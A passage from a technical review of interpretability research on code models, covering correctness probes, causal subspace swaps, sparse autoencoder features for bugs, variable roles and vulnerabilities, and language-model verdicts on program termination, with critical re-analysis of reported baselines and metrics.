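They trained R only on programs that the model had classified correctly. For these programs, the model outputs "Yes" exactly when the program passes, so training does not favour a subspace that encodes whether the program passes over one that encodes the model's verdict.

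Even perfect control over a variable does not settle what a subspace represents. In a language task, Geiger and colleagues found a subspace for the variable "this word implies that word", as "dog" implies "mammal". Swapping its contents always had the intended effect, but they later found that it held the identities of the two words, not the relation between them.

### When the programming language changes

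Campos and colleagues checked whether the predictors still work in a different programming language, using 454 problems in Python, C++ and Java from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming challenges. They trained each predictor on one language and tested it on the others, always on new problems. The table shows the AUROC for predicting whether the model's verdict is correct.

| Predictor | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
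|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Value probe | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

For Qwen3-Coder, the ordinary probe and the value probe did equally well in the language they were trained on, but the value probe's performance dropped much less when the language changed. It beat the best non-causal method for each pair of languages by an average of 0.042 (95% interval ±0.021). For gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly ahead.

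The choice of directions in the subspace matters for transfer. In a new language, a probe on Qwen3-Coder's learned six-dimensional subspace scored 0.70 to 0.75, while the same probe trained on random six-dimensional subspaces scored 0.48 to 0.61. The random subspaces control for the possibility that a probe on six numbers transfers better only because it has fewer ways to fit accidents of the training data. Counterfactual simulation, which performs the swap at prediction time, runs the model 16 more times per candidate and does no better for Qwen3-Coder than applying the probe to the subspace.

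The causal methods' advantage is also limited to the verdict. When the target was whether the program passes its tests, neither causal method beat the best non-causal method in a new language.

The predictors of Qwen3-Coder's verdicts transferred less well between benchmarks than between languages. Those trained on LiveCodeBench all scored between 0.45 and 0.49 on BigCodeBench, slightly worse than guessing. When trained on BigCodeBench and tested on LiveCodeBench, the two causal methods scored 0.68 and 0.70, but confidence scored 0.67 without any training. A method that needs several hours of GPU time per layer should beat confidence by more than this.

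### Control without information about the truth

In layers 17 to 21 of gpt-oss, 91% to 95% of swaps changed the verdict as intended. But in new languages, the value probe on those subspaces predicted whether the verdict was correct with an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.58, no better than on random subspaces.

The value probe's design helps explain this. The probe learns to tell a "Yes" state from a "No" state, and its score is how far its prediction lies from 50%. The method assumes that a clearer state indicates a more reliable verdict, but an AUROC near 0.5 means that wrong verdicts score about as high as right ones. By those layers, gpt-oss may already represent a definite answer, with little information about its uncertainty left in this subspace.

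At layers 11 and 13, by contrast, swaps succeeded only 54% to 64% of the time, but the subspaces predicted the correctness of verdicts in new languages with an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.68. That swap success rate may be little better than doing nothing, because a swap with no effect still counts as a success whenever the two verdicts agree.

However, layers that strongly control a model's verdict can still help predict whether it is right. In Qwen3-Coder, the late layers did so even though 95% of swaps there succeeded. For natural language, Huang and colleagues found that subspaces with more successful swaps generally predicted correctness better, but this relationship disappeared as the success rate approached 100%.

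The verdicts in this study are also immediate, given without reasoning first. On a sample of 498 programs, letting gpt-oss reason before it answered raised its balanced accuracy from 62.4% to 67.8%. A subspace that controls the immediate answer may play little part in how the model judges code when it reasons first.

### Hard problems and wrong programs

Even a good AUROC for correctness may say little about individual programs. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model writes ten solutions to an easy problem and ten to a hard one. Nine of the easy solutions pass, but only one of the hard ones does. We compare two predictors:

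- Predictor A recognises only the problem. It gives every easy solution a score of 0.9 and every hard one a score of 0.1.
- Predictor B always ranks passing solutions above failing ones for the same problem, but its scores for the hard problem are too high. They are 0.9 for passing and 0.6 for failing solutions, against 0.5 and 0.2 on the easy problem.

The pooled AUROC compares every passing solution with every failing one, which gives 10 × 10 = 100 pairs. Predictor A is right on the 81 pairs that match a passing solution to the easy problem with a failing solution to the hard one. It ties on the 18 pairs from the same problem and is wrong on the remaining pair. With ties counting half, its AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. Predictor B is right on only 19 pairs.

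| Predictor | Pooled AUROC | AUROC within problems |
|---|---|---|
| A: recognises the problem | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| B: ranks solutions to the same problem | 0.19 | 1.00 |

Predictor A is useful for deciding which problems need more testing, but not for choosing among solutions to the same problem. It also provides no evidence that the model represents whether a particular program is correct.

The real predictors behaved much like predictor A. When Campos and colleagues predicted program correctness in a new language, the pooled AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.81, but within problems every method scored between 0.58 and 0.64. The causal methods' lead on Qwen3-Coder's verdicts also came from differences between problems. Within problems, all the trained methods scored about 0.62, so the value probe was mainly better at recognising problems on which the model's verdicts are often wrong.

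The researchers confirmed the effect with a probe that read the activation at the end of the problem description, before the model had written any code. The table compares how well this probe and probes that read later activations predict program correctness in the language used for training.

| Model and what it has processed | Pooled AUROC | AUROC within problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder: problem only | 0.891 | 0.514 |
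| Qwen3-Coder: problem and its own code | 0.895 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-Coder: problem, code and the question about correctness | 0.886 | 0.553 |
| gpt-oss: problem only | 0.720 | 0.524 |
| gpt-oss: problem and its own code | 0.864 | 0.781 |
| gpt-oss: problem, code and the question about correctness | 0.851 | 0.772 |

For Qwen3-Coder, a probe without access to the program does as well on the pooled measure as a probe with the complete code. A researcher who reported only the pooled score of 0.886 might conclude that the model represents whether its programs are correct, even though a probe can reach most of that score before the model writes the program.

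For gpt-oss, the probes carry information about individual programs, with scores of 0.77 and 0.78 within problems. But these scores fell to 0.61 and 0.62 in a new language, so the information was largely language-specific.

Comparing answers to the same question removes the question's difficulty as a cue but leaves others. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) paired right and wrong answers to the same reasoning question. In 78% of the pairs, the conclusion came later in the right answer than in the wrong one. A classifier using only word counts picked the right answer in 76% of pairs, while a probe on the model's activations over the same stretch of text did so in 71%.

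The model's confidence is another baseline that a probe should beat. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) compared the two on problems where some attempts passed and others failed. For DiffuCoder, a model that generates code by gradually filling in masked tokens, the probe had an AUROC of 0.842 and the best confidence measure had 0.838. For Qwen2.5-Coder, confidence had the higher AUROC, 0.703 compared with 0.677 for the probe.

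### Probes that fit well but change nothing

Some directions track a quantity almost perfectly but have no effect on the output. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that many probes can be equally accurate while using different directions. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't identify the direction the model uses. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) shows how the usual way of fitting a probe can select a useless one.

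The researchers studied a small transformer that predicts the output of a random process with three hidden states. At each step, the process may change state, and it emits a symbol whose probabilities depend on the state. An ideal predictor tracks the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. These probabilities, called the belief state, can be calculated exactly and determine the correct prediction for the next symbol. The researchers therefore knew what values a probe should recover and how the output should change if the belief state changed.

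They fitted one probe by ordinary least squares, which minimises only the squared error, and others by ridge regression, which adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights. Then they changed the activations so that each probe would output a different belief state, and compared the transformer's output with the correct prediction for that state. For DAS, the error of fit is that of a linear readout on the subspace it found.

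| Method | Error of the fit | Error after the intervention | Variance of activations along the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 |
| DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 |

The least-squares probe fits about 40 times better than the ridge probe, but its error after an intervention is about 110 times larger. Moving the activations along the least-squares probe's directions hardly affects the output.

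The explanation is in the formula for the weights. Describe the activations by uncorrelated directions (their principal components). The weight that a probe gives to one such direction is

w = c / (σ² + λ/n),

where c is the covariance between the activation along that direction and the target, σ² is the variance of the activation along it, and n is the number of examples. Ordinary least squares is the case λ = 0, so a direction along which activations barely vary can get a huge weight from a tiny covariance.

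As an invented example, suppose the network uses a direction with variance 4 and covariance 1.6 with the probe's target, and does not use a direction with variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. Least squares gives them weights of 1.6/4 = 0.4 and 0.001/0.0001 = 10. The smallest change to the activations that raises this probe's reading by 1 moves them by 0.1 along the unused direction and 0.004 along the used one. With λ/n = 1, the weights become 0.32 and 0.001, and the smallest change that raises the reading by 1 moves the activations by about 3.1 along the used direction.

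Sampling noise can produce such a tiny covariance, but it did not in the small transformer, because the data included every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. When the researchers held out some sequences for testing, the least-squares probe still fitted them about ten times better than the ridge probe did, so the usual check on held-out data would not have caught this failure.

They repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7B, with people's birth years as the target. Copying the component along the least-squares direction from one person's representation to another's left the error at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. Ridge regression reduced it to 7.1 and DAS to 6.4. This time the problem did show up on held-out data, since the least-squares probe's error rose from 0.05 on its training examples to 0.38 on new ones.

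Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing λ by how well interventions work. This is sensible, but the researcher must already be able to run the causal test, so the penalty cannot replace it. Their theory also covers only probes that predict a number, whereas most correctness probes are classifiers.

### Why neither test can replace the other

When a probe agrees with an oracle on new programs, and shortcuts can't explain the agreement, the activations contain information about the property, though later layers may not use it. When swapping activations between runs changes the answer as intended, the later layers do use what was copied. But the swap would work the same way if the copied activations encoded a misclassification, because a model that misclassifies a program as correct will answer "Yes" for the same internal reason as a model that is right.

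Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between what probes can decode and what affects the answer in an image model that counts objects. They copied the middle-layer activation at an object's position from an image with two objects into an image with one. The answer changed from 1 to 2, although probes at such positions recovered the count poorly. In the final layers, probes at object positions were over 90% accurate, but copying those activations no longer changed the answer. The network had probably moved the count elsewhere by then.

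Directions for truth in natural language show a milder version of the mismatch. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found a direction that separated true from false statements across many subjects. Intervening along it made Llama 3.1 8B slightly worse at preferring correct answers on factual questions, while intervening along most directions specific to one subject made it slightly better.

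A more decisive test for code would use programs that the model misjudges. Suppose a model wrongly accepts one failing program and rightly rejects another, and a researcher copies the subspace's activations from the first run into the second. The answer should change from "No" to "Yes" if the subspace encodes the model's verdict, but stay at "No" if it encodes whether the program is correct, because both programs fail. Swaps between correctly judged programs can't distinguish these cases, because the model's verdict matches the program's actual correctness in every run.

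## Sparse autoencoder features for bugs, correctness and variable roles

Fitting a direction to labels may produce one that the model never uses as a unit. Sparse autoencoders learn features without labels, so a feature that activated on exactly the programs with some property would be better evidence that the model itself represents that distinction.

### Failing and passing solutions

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) looked for features of this kind in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google with public autoencoders for every layer. The model wrote solutions to MBPP, a collection of about 1,000 short Python problems, and a solution counted as correct if it passed all three of the problem's tests. Using half the problems, Tahimic and Cheng chose one feature that was more active when the model went on to fail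 and another that was more active when it went on to pass, then tested both on other problems.

The failure feature had an F1 of 0.821 and the success feature only 0.504. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that Gemma encodes incorrect code as an anomaly but has no corresponding representation of correct code. However, Gemma solved only 29.9% of the problems, so a rule that always predicts failure is right 70.1% of the time and misses no failures. Its F1 is 2 × 0.701 × 1 / (0.701 + 1) = 0.824, slightly higher than the failure feature's.

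| Feature | Share of detections that are right | Share of cases detected | F1 | F1 of always giving that answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts failure | 0.703 | 0.985 | 0.821 | 0.824 |
| Predicts success | 0.362 | 0.828 | 0.504 | 0.460 |

The failure feature does no better than the constant answer, and the success feature does slightly better. Both have an AUROC of about 0.6, and AUROC doesn't depend on how common failures are, so the two features seem to carry about the same small amount of information. The asymmetry comes from how often the model fails. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma fits this explanation. It solves 38.4% of the problems, so always predicting failure would give an F1 of 0.762, close to the failure feature's 0.772.

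Tahimic and Cheng read the features at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. Like the probes that Campos and colleagues trained on problem descriptions, a feature at that point can only reflect how hard the problem is. Raising the sampling temperature makes the model's choice of tokens more random, but it can't affect the feature. The F1 rose from 0.821 to 0.986 as the temperature went from 0 to 1.4, and that rise can only come from changes in the labels, though Tahimic and Cheng take it as a sign of robustness. Always predicting failure would also score 0.986 if about 97% of the programs failed.

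For steering, Tahimic and Cheng chose a feature that was active more often on passing solutions than on failing ones. Adding its direction fixed 4.04% of the failing solutions and broke 14.66% of the passing ones. Out of 1,000 problems, it would fix about 28 solutions and break about 44, so the model would solve about 16 fewer. They suggest steering only when the failure feature predicts an error. But at the threshold used for the table, that feature flags about 98% of all solutions, including nearly all the passing ones, so the restriction would protect almost no passing solutions.

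They also removed the steering direction from the model's weights. This broke 83.6% of the passing solutions, while removing a control feature broke 19.0%. Without the steering direction, the model often produced only comments or nothing at all, so it seems to need the direction to write any code, correct or not. The control feature was in layer 1 and the steering feature in layer 16. A control from layer 16 that was equally active on code would be fairer.

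### Buggy and patched Java functions

Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, took their labels from bug fixes, pairing each buggy Java function with its patched version. They ran GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B on the functions and selected the autoencoder features that differed most within pairs. They then trained a random forest on these features, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to tell buggy functions from patched ones. For comparison, they trained simple classifiers on weighted word counts and fine-tuned three other transformers for the task.

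The features beat the other classifiers on all three datasets, with a best F1 of 0.89 on GitBug-Java, 0.76 on Defects4J, and 0.67 on a set of functions with artificially inserted bugs. The result on inserted bugs is no better than answering "buggy" every time, which gives an F1 of 0.667 because half of the functions are buggy. The highest score comes from a test set of only about 36 functions, because GitBug-Java contributed 90 bugs and a fifth of the data was used for testing. Melo and colleagues also tried every layer and several numbers of features, so the best result is probably partly due to luck.

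The study has no causal test. It also has no comparison with a classifier trained on GPT-2's raw activations, so we can't tell whether the autoencoder helped or whether the activations would have done as well by themselves. Melo and colleagues warn that autoencoders can produce interpretable-looking features even from untrained networks, so their features may reflect superficial patterns in the text. Repeating the experiment on a model with random weights, as Karvonen and colleagues did for chess, would test this.

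### Why a property may have no feature of its own

A search for one matching feature can fail even when the property is easy to read from the activations. *A is for Absorption* (2024) studies feature splitting, in which a single feature in a small dictionary becomes two or more in a larger one. The sparsity penalty is one reason this happens.

Suppose a model adds a direction u to its activation at every loop that always ends. It also adds v₁ if the loop counts down, v₂ if it goes through a list, and v₃ if it stops at a `break`. All four directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. At a countdown loop that always ends, the activation is h = u + v₁.

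An autoencoder can reconstruct h exactly in two ways:

- With separate features u and v₁, both coefficients are 1, so the sparsity penalty ‖z‖₁ is 2.
- With one merged feature, (u + v₁)/√2, the coefficient is √2, so the penalty is about 1.41.

If the dictionary is large enough, training favours the merged feature, and the same is true for the other kinds of loop. The dictionary then has no feature for "always ends". A linear probe on the raw activations would still classify every loop correctly, because u·h is 1 for every loop that always ends and 0 for every other loop.

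A search for the best single feature would miss a property that is split across several features. Suppose that of 100 loops that terminate, 40 count down, 35 go through a list and 25 stop at a `break`, and that each kind has a feature that fires on all loops of that kind and no others. The best single feature raises no false alarms but detects only 40 of the 100 loops, so its F1 is 0.57. Classifying a loop as terminating when any of the three features fires gives an F1 of 1.

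Researchers can look for splitting by training classifiers limited to k features and increasing k. In *A is for Absorption*, a classifier for words that begin with L improved sharply when k went from 1 to 2, while the one for N hardly changed. A related problem, absorption, occurs when a general feature stays inactive on some inputs because a more specific feature covers them. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries.

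Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that smaller dictionaries lack some features that larger ones have, and that features in larger dictionaries can often be broken down further. They suggest choosing a size that suits the task. The lack of a termination feature in a dictionary of any size therefore doesn't show that the model doesn't represent termination. To argue that, a researcher would also have to show that probes on the raw activations fail and that the model can't answer questions about termination.

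### What a variable is for

In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) include the comparison with raw activations. They study variable roles, Jorma Sajaniemi's classification of how programmers use variables. For example, a "stepper" moves through a predictable series of values, a "gatherer" accumulates data, and a "most-recent holder" keeps the latest value. If a loop over measurements contains `total = total + x`, `total` is a gatherer. Changing the line to `total = x` makes `total` a most-recent holder.

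Hand-specified rules assign the labels by searching a graph of each program's syntax, control flow and data flow. These rules are closer to a heuristic static analyser than to a verifier. On a sample of 660 variables, a human annotator agreed with 85.5% of the roles the rules assigned, but the rules found only 67.8% of the roles the annotator assigned. The second figure may be higher on ordinary code, because the sample deliberately included variables whose roles the rules were likely to miss. Even so, some variables that lack the label for a role probably have that role.

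The researchers matched each variable that had a role with a similar one that lacked the label, and tested four ways of telling them apart in five models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. They also made 1,698 edits that remove a role, such as the change to `total` above, and checked how often each method scored the original above the edited version. Language models reviewed these edits, but nobody ran the programs. The table shows the range of averages across the five models.

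| Predictor | AUROC on matched variables | Original ranked above its edited version |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on raw activations | 0.906–0.913 | 81–88% |
| Linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction | 0.857–0.881 | 74–78% |
| Linear probe on 64 features | 0.853–0.878 | 72–75% |
| Best single feature | 0.722–0.782 | 62–71% |

On matched variables, 64 features recover most of what one feature misses. We would expect this pattern from splitting, but other ways of spreading a role over several features would also produce it. When each pair is an original program and its edited version, a classifier that sees only the characters of the code ranks 75% of pairs correctly. The probes on raw activations clearly beat this classifier, but the probes on 64 features do not. The reconstruction also loses some of the information that distinguishes an original from its edit, so using more features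 from the same dictionary may not be enough.

Even the probes on raw activations still assigned the old role to 68% to 71% of the edited programs, at the thresholds that worked best on other data. For instance, if the threshold is 0.5 and a probe scores the original at 0.9 and the edited version at 0.7, it ranks the pair correctly but classifies both variables as gatherers. Rankings alone would not reveal this error.

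Results also depend on the position at which a researcher reads the activations. In the `total` example, the edit comes after the first `total` on the line, so the activation there is the same for both versions. In one of the layers tested, probes ranked only 50% to 59% of the pairs correctly at the variable's own position, compared with 79% to 92% at the end of the statement. Most of the study's results come from an extra mention of the variable that the researchers inserted after the statement.

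Replacing variable names with neutral ones lowered the AUROC of the raw-activation probes by only 0.6 to 1.7 points. Comments and other names stayed in place, so the probes may still have relied on those.

### Changing a role without breaking the program

Vasson and colleagues also tested whether role features affect the code a model writes. They removed the directions of selected features from three Gemma models and ran the models on MBPP problems. Software could then check whether the role had disappeared and whether the program passed its tests.

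Removing the features eliminated the role in 244 of 387 cases, but the program also passed its tests in only 21 of these. Depending on the model, this combined success rate was 1.3 to 3.7 percentage points higher than for removing random features from the same layer, but none of the differences was statistically clear. Without the tests, the 244 cases would look like good evidence of control over roles.

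Adding a direction had weaker effects. In Gemma 2 2B, it introduced a missing role in 10% to 19% of the relevant programs. In one selected example from Gemma 3 4B, steering turned a function that just returned 0 into a working search for the most frequent item. In other examples in the paper, steering broke correct programs.

Steering with features is unreliable outside code too. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) reproduced basic steering but found it sensitive to the layer, the strength and the context. In code, a test run shows immediately when steering has broken something, although exact labels would not make steering more reliable.

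### Vulnerability labels without a verifier

Two studies from 2026 look for the parts of a model that handle security vulnerabilities, but neither uses labels from a sound verifier. In *Dissecting the Black Box*, Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B to classify 472 C and C++ functions from PrimeVul as vulnerable or safe. PrimeVul takes its labels from the history of security fixes, and 86% to 92% of them are correct. They then used Circuit Tracer, a tool that follows the influence of sparse features and other components through a model.

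They conclude that the model mainly detects safe patterns, such as bounds checks, and classifies a function as vulnerable when it finds none. Their main evidence is that the five highest-ranked attention heads attend mostly to a few tokens in safe functions but spread their attention across many tokens in vulnerable ones.

Function length might explain this. Attention weights add up to 1, so they tend to be smaller when a function has more tokens. The vulnerable functions were probably much longer, since Al Atiiq and colleagues count 25,000 to 220,000 active values per layer for them and 5,000 to 15,000 for safe ones. These counts must be totals over many tokens, because a layer of this model outputs only 2,304 numbers per token. Matching the functions by length would show whether the heads respond to safety rather than to length.

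One of the causal tests is also evidence against the theory that the model needs a safe pattern to call a function safe. If the theory were right, disabling a head that detects safe patterns should make the model call safe functions vulnerable. The researchers disabled one of the five heads and tested the model only on functions it had classified correctly. Accuracy fell to 95.1% on safe functions and 61.5% on vulnerable ones. Damaging whole layers had a similar effect. With layer 11 removed, accuracy was 64.9% on safe functions and 6.0% on vulnerable ones. The damaged model apparently tends to answer "safe".

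A verifier could supply a better test. Suppose a program writes to position i of an array with n elements, where i is never negative. The check `i < n` makes the write safe, but `i <= n` allows a write one position past the end. A head that only recognises bounds checks would respond the same way to both versions, although their correct labels differ.

In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, Yan and Yao (2026) counted code as safe if CodeQL, a static analyser that searches for known kinds of vulnerability, raised no warning. They note that nobody has measured how many vulnerabilities CodeQL misses. They used GPT-4.1 to judge whether the code did what it was meant to do. Its verdicts closely matched a human annotator's, and unit tests supported its overall results for the three kinds of vulnerability that had tests.

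Yan and Yao studied attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B rather than autoencoder features. For each head, they measured how well a probe could tell safe code from vulnerable code, and how much disabling the head changed the model's preference for the safe version. Among the 256 heads with the best probes, the rankings on these two measures were almost unrelated, with a correlation no stronger than 0.072 for any of the five vulnerability types. As with the probes for code correctness, a probe that worked well did not identify the parts of the model that control the output.

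They then steered the heads that had a causal effect, adding one direction for safety and another for correctness. The table gives percentages before and after steering, on 51 to 70 new programming tasks per type.

| Vulnerability type | Flagged by CodeQL | Judged to work |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe deserialization | 64.7 → 0.0 | 58.8 → 94.1 |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9 → 3.9 | 90.2 → 82.3 |
| Code injection | 51.0 → 37.2 | 25.5 → 27.5 |
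| Path traversal | 32.9 → 30.0 | 72.9 → 61.4 |
| Improper certificate validation | 5.9 → 7.8 | 41.2 → 60.8 |

These results use the settings that worked best on the tasks in the table, so they are somewhat optimistic. When Yan and Yao chose the settings on separate data, steering still improved the combined safety and correctness score for four of the five types.

The result is impressive for unsafe deserialization, in which a program loads untrusted data in a way that can run an attacker's code. In the training pairs for this type, though, the safe version mostly replaces one dangerous function with a safer one, so the direction may represent a choice between library functions rather than safety in general. CodeQL also supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so the measured vulnerability rate would fall even if steering moved the model to a dangerous pattern that CodeQL doesn't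 recognise. Attacking the generated programs would help check for this, because a successful attack proves that a program is vulnerable even when CodeQL raises no warning.

### Which faults exact labels would remove

Without program labels, researchers usually have one language model explain a feature and another score the explanation by using it to judge where the feature fires. Chen (2026) found in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that the way the test examples are built can reveal the answers.

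Chen examined 500 features of GPT-2 Small on Neuronpedia, a public website for such features. In the test of a feature's explanation, a scorer sees short pieces of text with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens fit the explanation. Neuronpedia cuts its positive examples around the feature's strongest activation, so that activation is on the middle token in 91.3% of them. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token is marked gave a balanced accuracy of 97.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the explanations. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's code.

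Chen found no sign that the language models used the middle-token cue, and did not show that the cue changed which features scored best. On text cut at random positions, one scorer's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 when it received the right explanation and at 0.013 when it received another feature's. But on the original examples, a high score is weak evidence for an explanation, because a rule that ignores the explanation can score even higher.

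Oracle labels would remove this fault if the researcher chose the programs without looking at the feature's activations. To test the explanation "loops that always end", the researcher would run a checker on a fixed collection of loops and count how often the feature's activation matches the checker's result. This test would need no model to judge the explanation, and no marks or cropped examples. Length and names could still reveal the label, so the researcher should also report the best score a classifier can reach from the text alone, as Vasson and colleagues do.

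Exact labels would not fix a bad measure. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested the measures in SAEBench, the standard collection for comparing autoencoders. Part of the test used artificial activations, each a sum of directions from a known list of 16,384. Every label was exact, so Chanin could calculate how well each of 35 autoencoders had recovered the true directions.

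Two of the measures, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, failed anyway. Spurious correlation removal trains a probe on examples where two concepts always occur together, then measures how much deleting the features for one concept corrects the probe. At its usual setting, it scored a dictionary made of the true directions below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. Targeted probe perturbation measures whether deleting the features for one class harms the probe for that class more than the others. At its usual setting, its scores had almost no correlation with dictionary quality (−0.03). On the language model Gemma 2 2B, scores on both measures could fall as an autoencoder was trained more.

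Classifiers limited to k features did better. For directions that the autoencoders were large enough to learn, the classifiers' accuracy correlated with dictionary quality at 0.49 to 0.76. But accuracy did not separate good dictionaries well, because with 16 features nearly every autoencoder scored above 99%, although their quality varied considerably. Harder properties might separate them better, and a checker can label those as easily as simple ones.

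Labels also don't ensure that two dictionaries contain the same features. Chanin cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features. The autoencoder studies of code described here used one published dictionary per layer, so the features they found for failures, bugs or roles might not appear in another. A researcher with a labelled collection of programs could repeat the search in several dictionaries and report how often it succeeds.

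## Termination and race freedom

Whether a program always terminates, or is free of races, depends on all its possible runs, so no single line or trace can establish that either property holds. A probe therefore has fewer shortcuts to the answer than it does for a variable's type, which is often written in the code, or its final value, which follows from a single run.

This advantage depends on which programs are chosen. Most loops in ordinary code count up to a fixed limit and end, so a probe could score well by recognising that pattern.

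No published study seems to probe a language model for termination or data races in programs, or to look for features that track them. Among the nearest work, Chen and colleagues studied only loops that end, and asked what value they return. *CodeCircuit* (2026) gives one example in which suppressing a single feature repaired a search function that might otherwise have looped forever, but it labels the feature "greedy matching". *Learning Reasoning World Models for Parallel Code* (2026) trains models on written reasoning about the races that ThreadSanitizer reports, and studies what models write rather than their activations.

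### Right verdicts without valid evidence

Researchers know more about models' answers. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, by researchers at Meta and elsewhere, tested five models on the 2,328 termination tasks of SV-COMP 2025. In 65.6% of the tasks, the program always terminates. All the models except GPT-4o reason before they answer, including CWM, an open model from Meta trained partly on execution traces.

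The researchers used the competition's scoring, which penalises wrong verdicts heavily. A correct "does not always end" verdict earned its point only if the model also supplied a valid witness. The four categories of program have equal weight in the score, but the smallest contains 34 programs and the largest about 1,800, so a program in the smallest category counts about 50 times as much as one in the largest.

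Each model answered every task 20 times. The single-answer score uses one of these answers, chosen at random. For the voting score, the researchers drew ten answers and accepted a verdict only if all the answers other than "unknown" agreed. Otherwise they recorded "unknown", which carries no penalty.

| Model or tool | Single answer | Voting | Correct "does not always end" verdicts with a valid witness |
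|---|---|---|---|
| PROTON | 3,685 | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 | 40.7% |
| UAutomizer | 3,334 | – | – |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 | 24.8% |
| AProVE | 2,219 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 | 27.3% |

PROTON, UAutomizer and AProVE were the competition's top three verification tools. With voting, GPT-5 and Claude scored between PROTON and UAutomizer. The comparison is loose because the tools had 15 minutes of processor time per task, while the models had ten attempts each. Voting helps mainly by avoiding penalties. It raised Qwen's score by 2,670 points while turning 23% of its verdicts into "unknown". These are 2025 models, and current ones probably do better.

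The last column is more relevant to interpretability. A witness here is a graph of program states and the lines that connect them, with a path into a cycle. GPT-5 was nearly always right about whether a program ends, but UAutomizer, which also served as the validator, confirmed fewer than half of GPT-5's witnesses. GPT-5 produced no malformed graphs, so they don't explain the low confirmation rate.

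The researchers interpret the difference as a gap between recognising a property and constructing a proof of it. Program length and the format may explain part of the gap. GPT-5's rejected witnesses were for programs that averaged 10,356 tokens, compared with 4,874 for the confirmed ones. On 40 short programs, three models gave a valid witness on the first attempt 75% to 80% of the time. Some rejections may also be due to the validator, which has to establish for itself that the cycle can repeat forever, as *Circuit-Based Program Verification* explains. The competition accepts a witness if any of several validators confirms it, but the study used only one.

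On the same short programs, the researchers asked the models for a simpler kind of evidence, a formula for exactly those inputs that make the program run forever. For the x − 2 loop, the formula is "x is odd". The answer "x = 7" would be marked wrong, even though the loop does run forever on 7, because it leaves out the other odd numbers. An automatic solver, Z3, checked whether each model's formula was logically equivalent to one written by a person. The models were right 82% to 87% of the time on the first attempt. On 40 further programs whose conditions involve products or squares, Claude's accuracy was 77%, down from 87%.

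Such a formula is also a more detailed label for a probe. A model could correctly guess "does not always end" from the loop's appearance, but that would not be enough to explain the result if its activations also distinguish starting values of 6 and 7 as the formula predicts.

The researchers think it unlikely that the model memorised the verdicts, partly because accuracy fell on longer programs and renaming variables made no difference. Neither observation is strong evidence, because longer programs are harder to memorise as well as harder to analyse, and the renaming test used a different benchmark.

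GPT-5 rarely made mistakes on simple loops, arrays and recursion, but often did on programs with several threads, where it failed on 15% of the main group. Threaded programs are therefore a better source of the errors that show whether a probe reads the model's conclusion.

### Provability in small transformers

The closest evidence from inside a model comes from Vompa and Tammet (2026), who trained small transformers on logic problems made of facts and rules in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*. Suppose statements 0 and 2 are facts, one rule derives 4 from 0 and 2 together, and another derives 3 from 4. Statement 3 is then provable in two steps. If we delete the second rule, 3 is no longer provable, but showing this requires checking that no other chain of rules leads to it.

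"Not provable" is similar to "race free" or "always ends", because each is a claim that nothing of a certain kind exists. Provability is easier to label, however, because a solver can apply the rules until nothing new follows, and always gets an answer.

Random problems contain many shortcuts. In the original data, how often the queried statement appeared had a correlation of 0.431 with whether it was provable. Vompa and Tammet added minimally different problems with the opposite label. They removed rules or facts until the proof failed, or added a rule that completed a proof, then made balancing changes to keep the problem's size and depth similar. The correlation was 0.078 in the combined data.

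The balance comes partly from cancellation, since the correlation among the added problems was −0.298. A model that could tell the added problems from the original ones could still use the cue, in opposite directions for the two groups. Vompa and Tammet acknowledge that more complex cues may remain.

They then tested whether the model's activations marked each statement as provable, including the intermediate steps of a proof. Their probe needs no training on the solver's labels. It rotates a middle layer's activations to line up with those of the output, then reads provability from them in the same way as at the output. It therefore has little opportunity to learn the task by itself, which was the main worry with probes for execution state.

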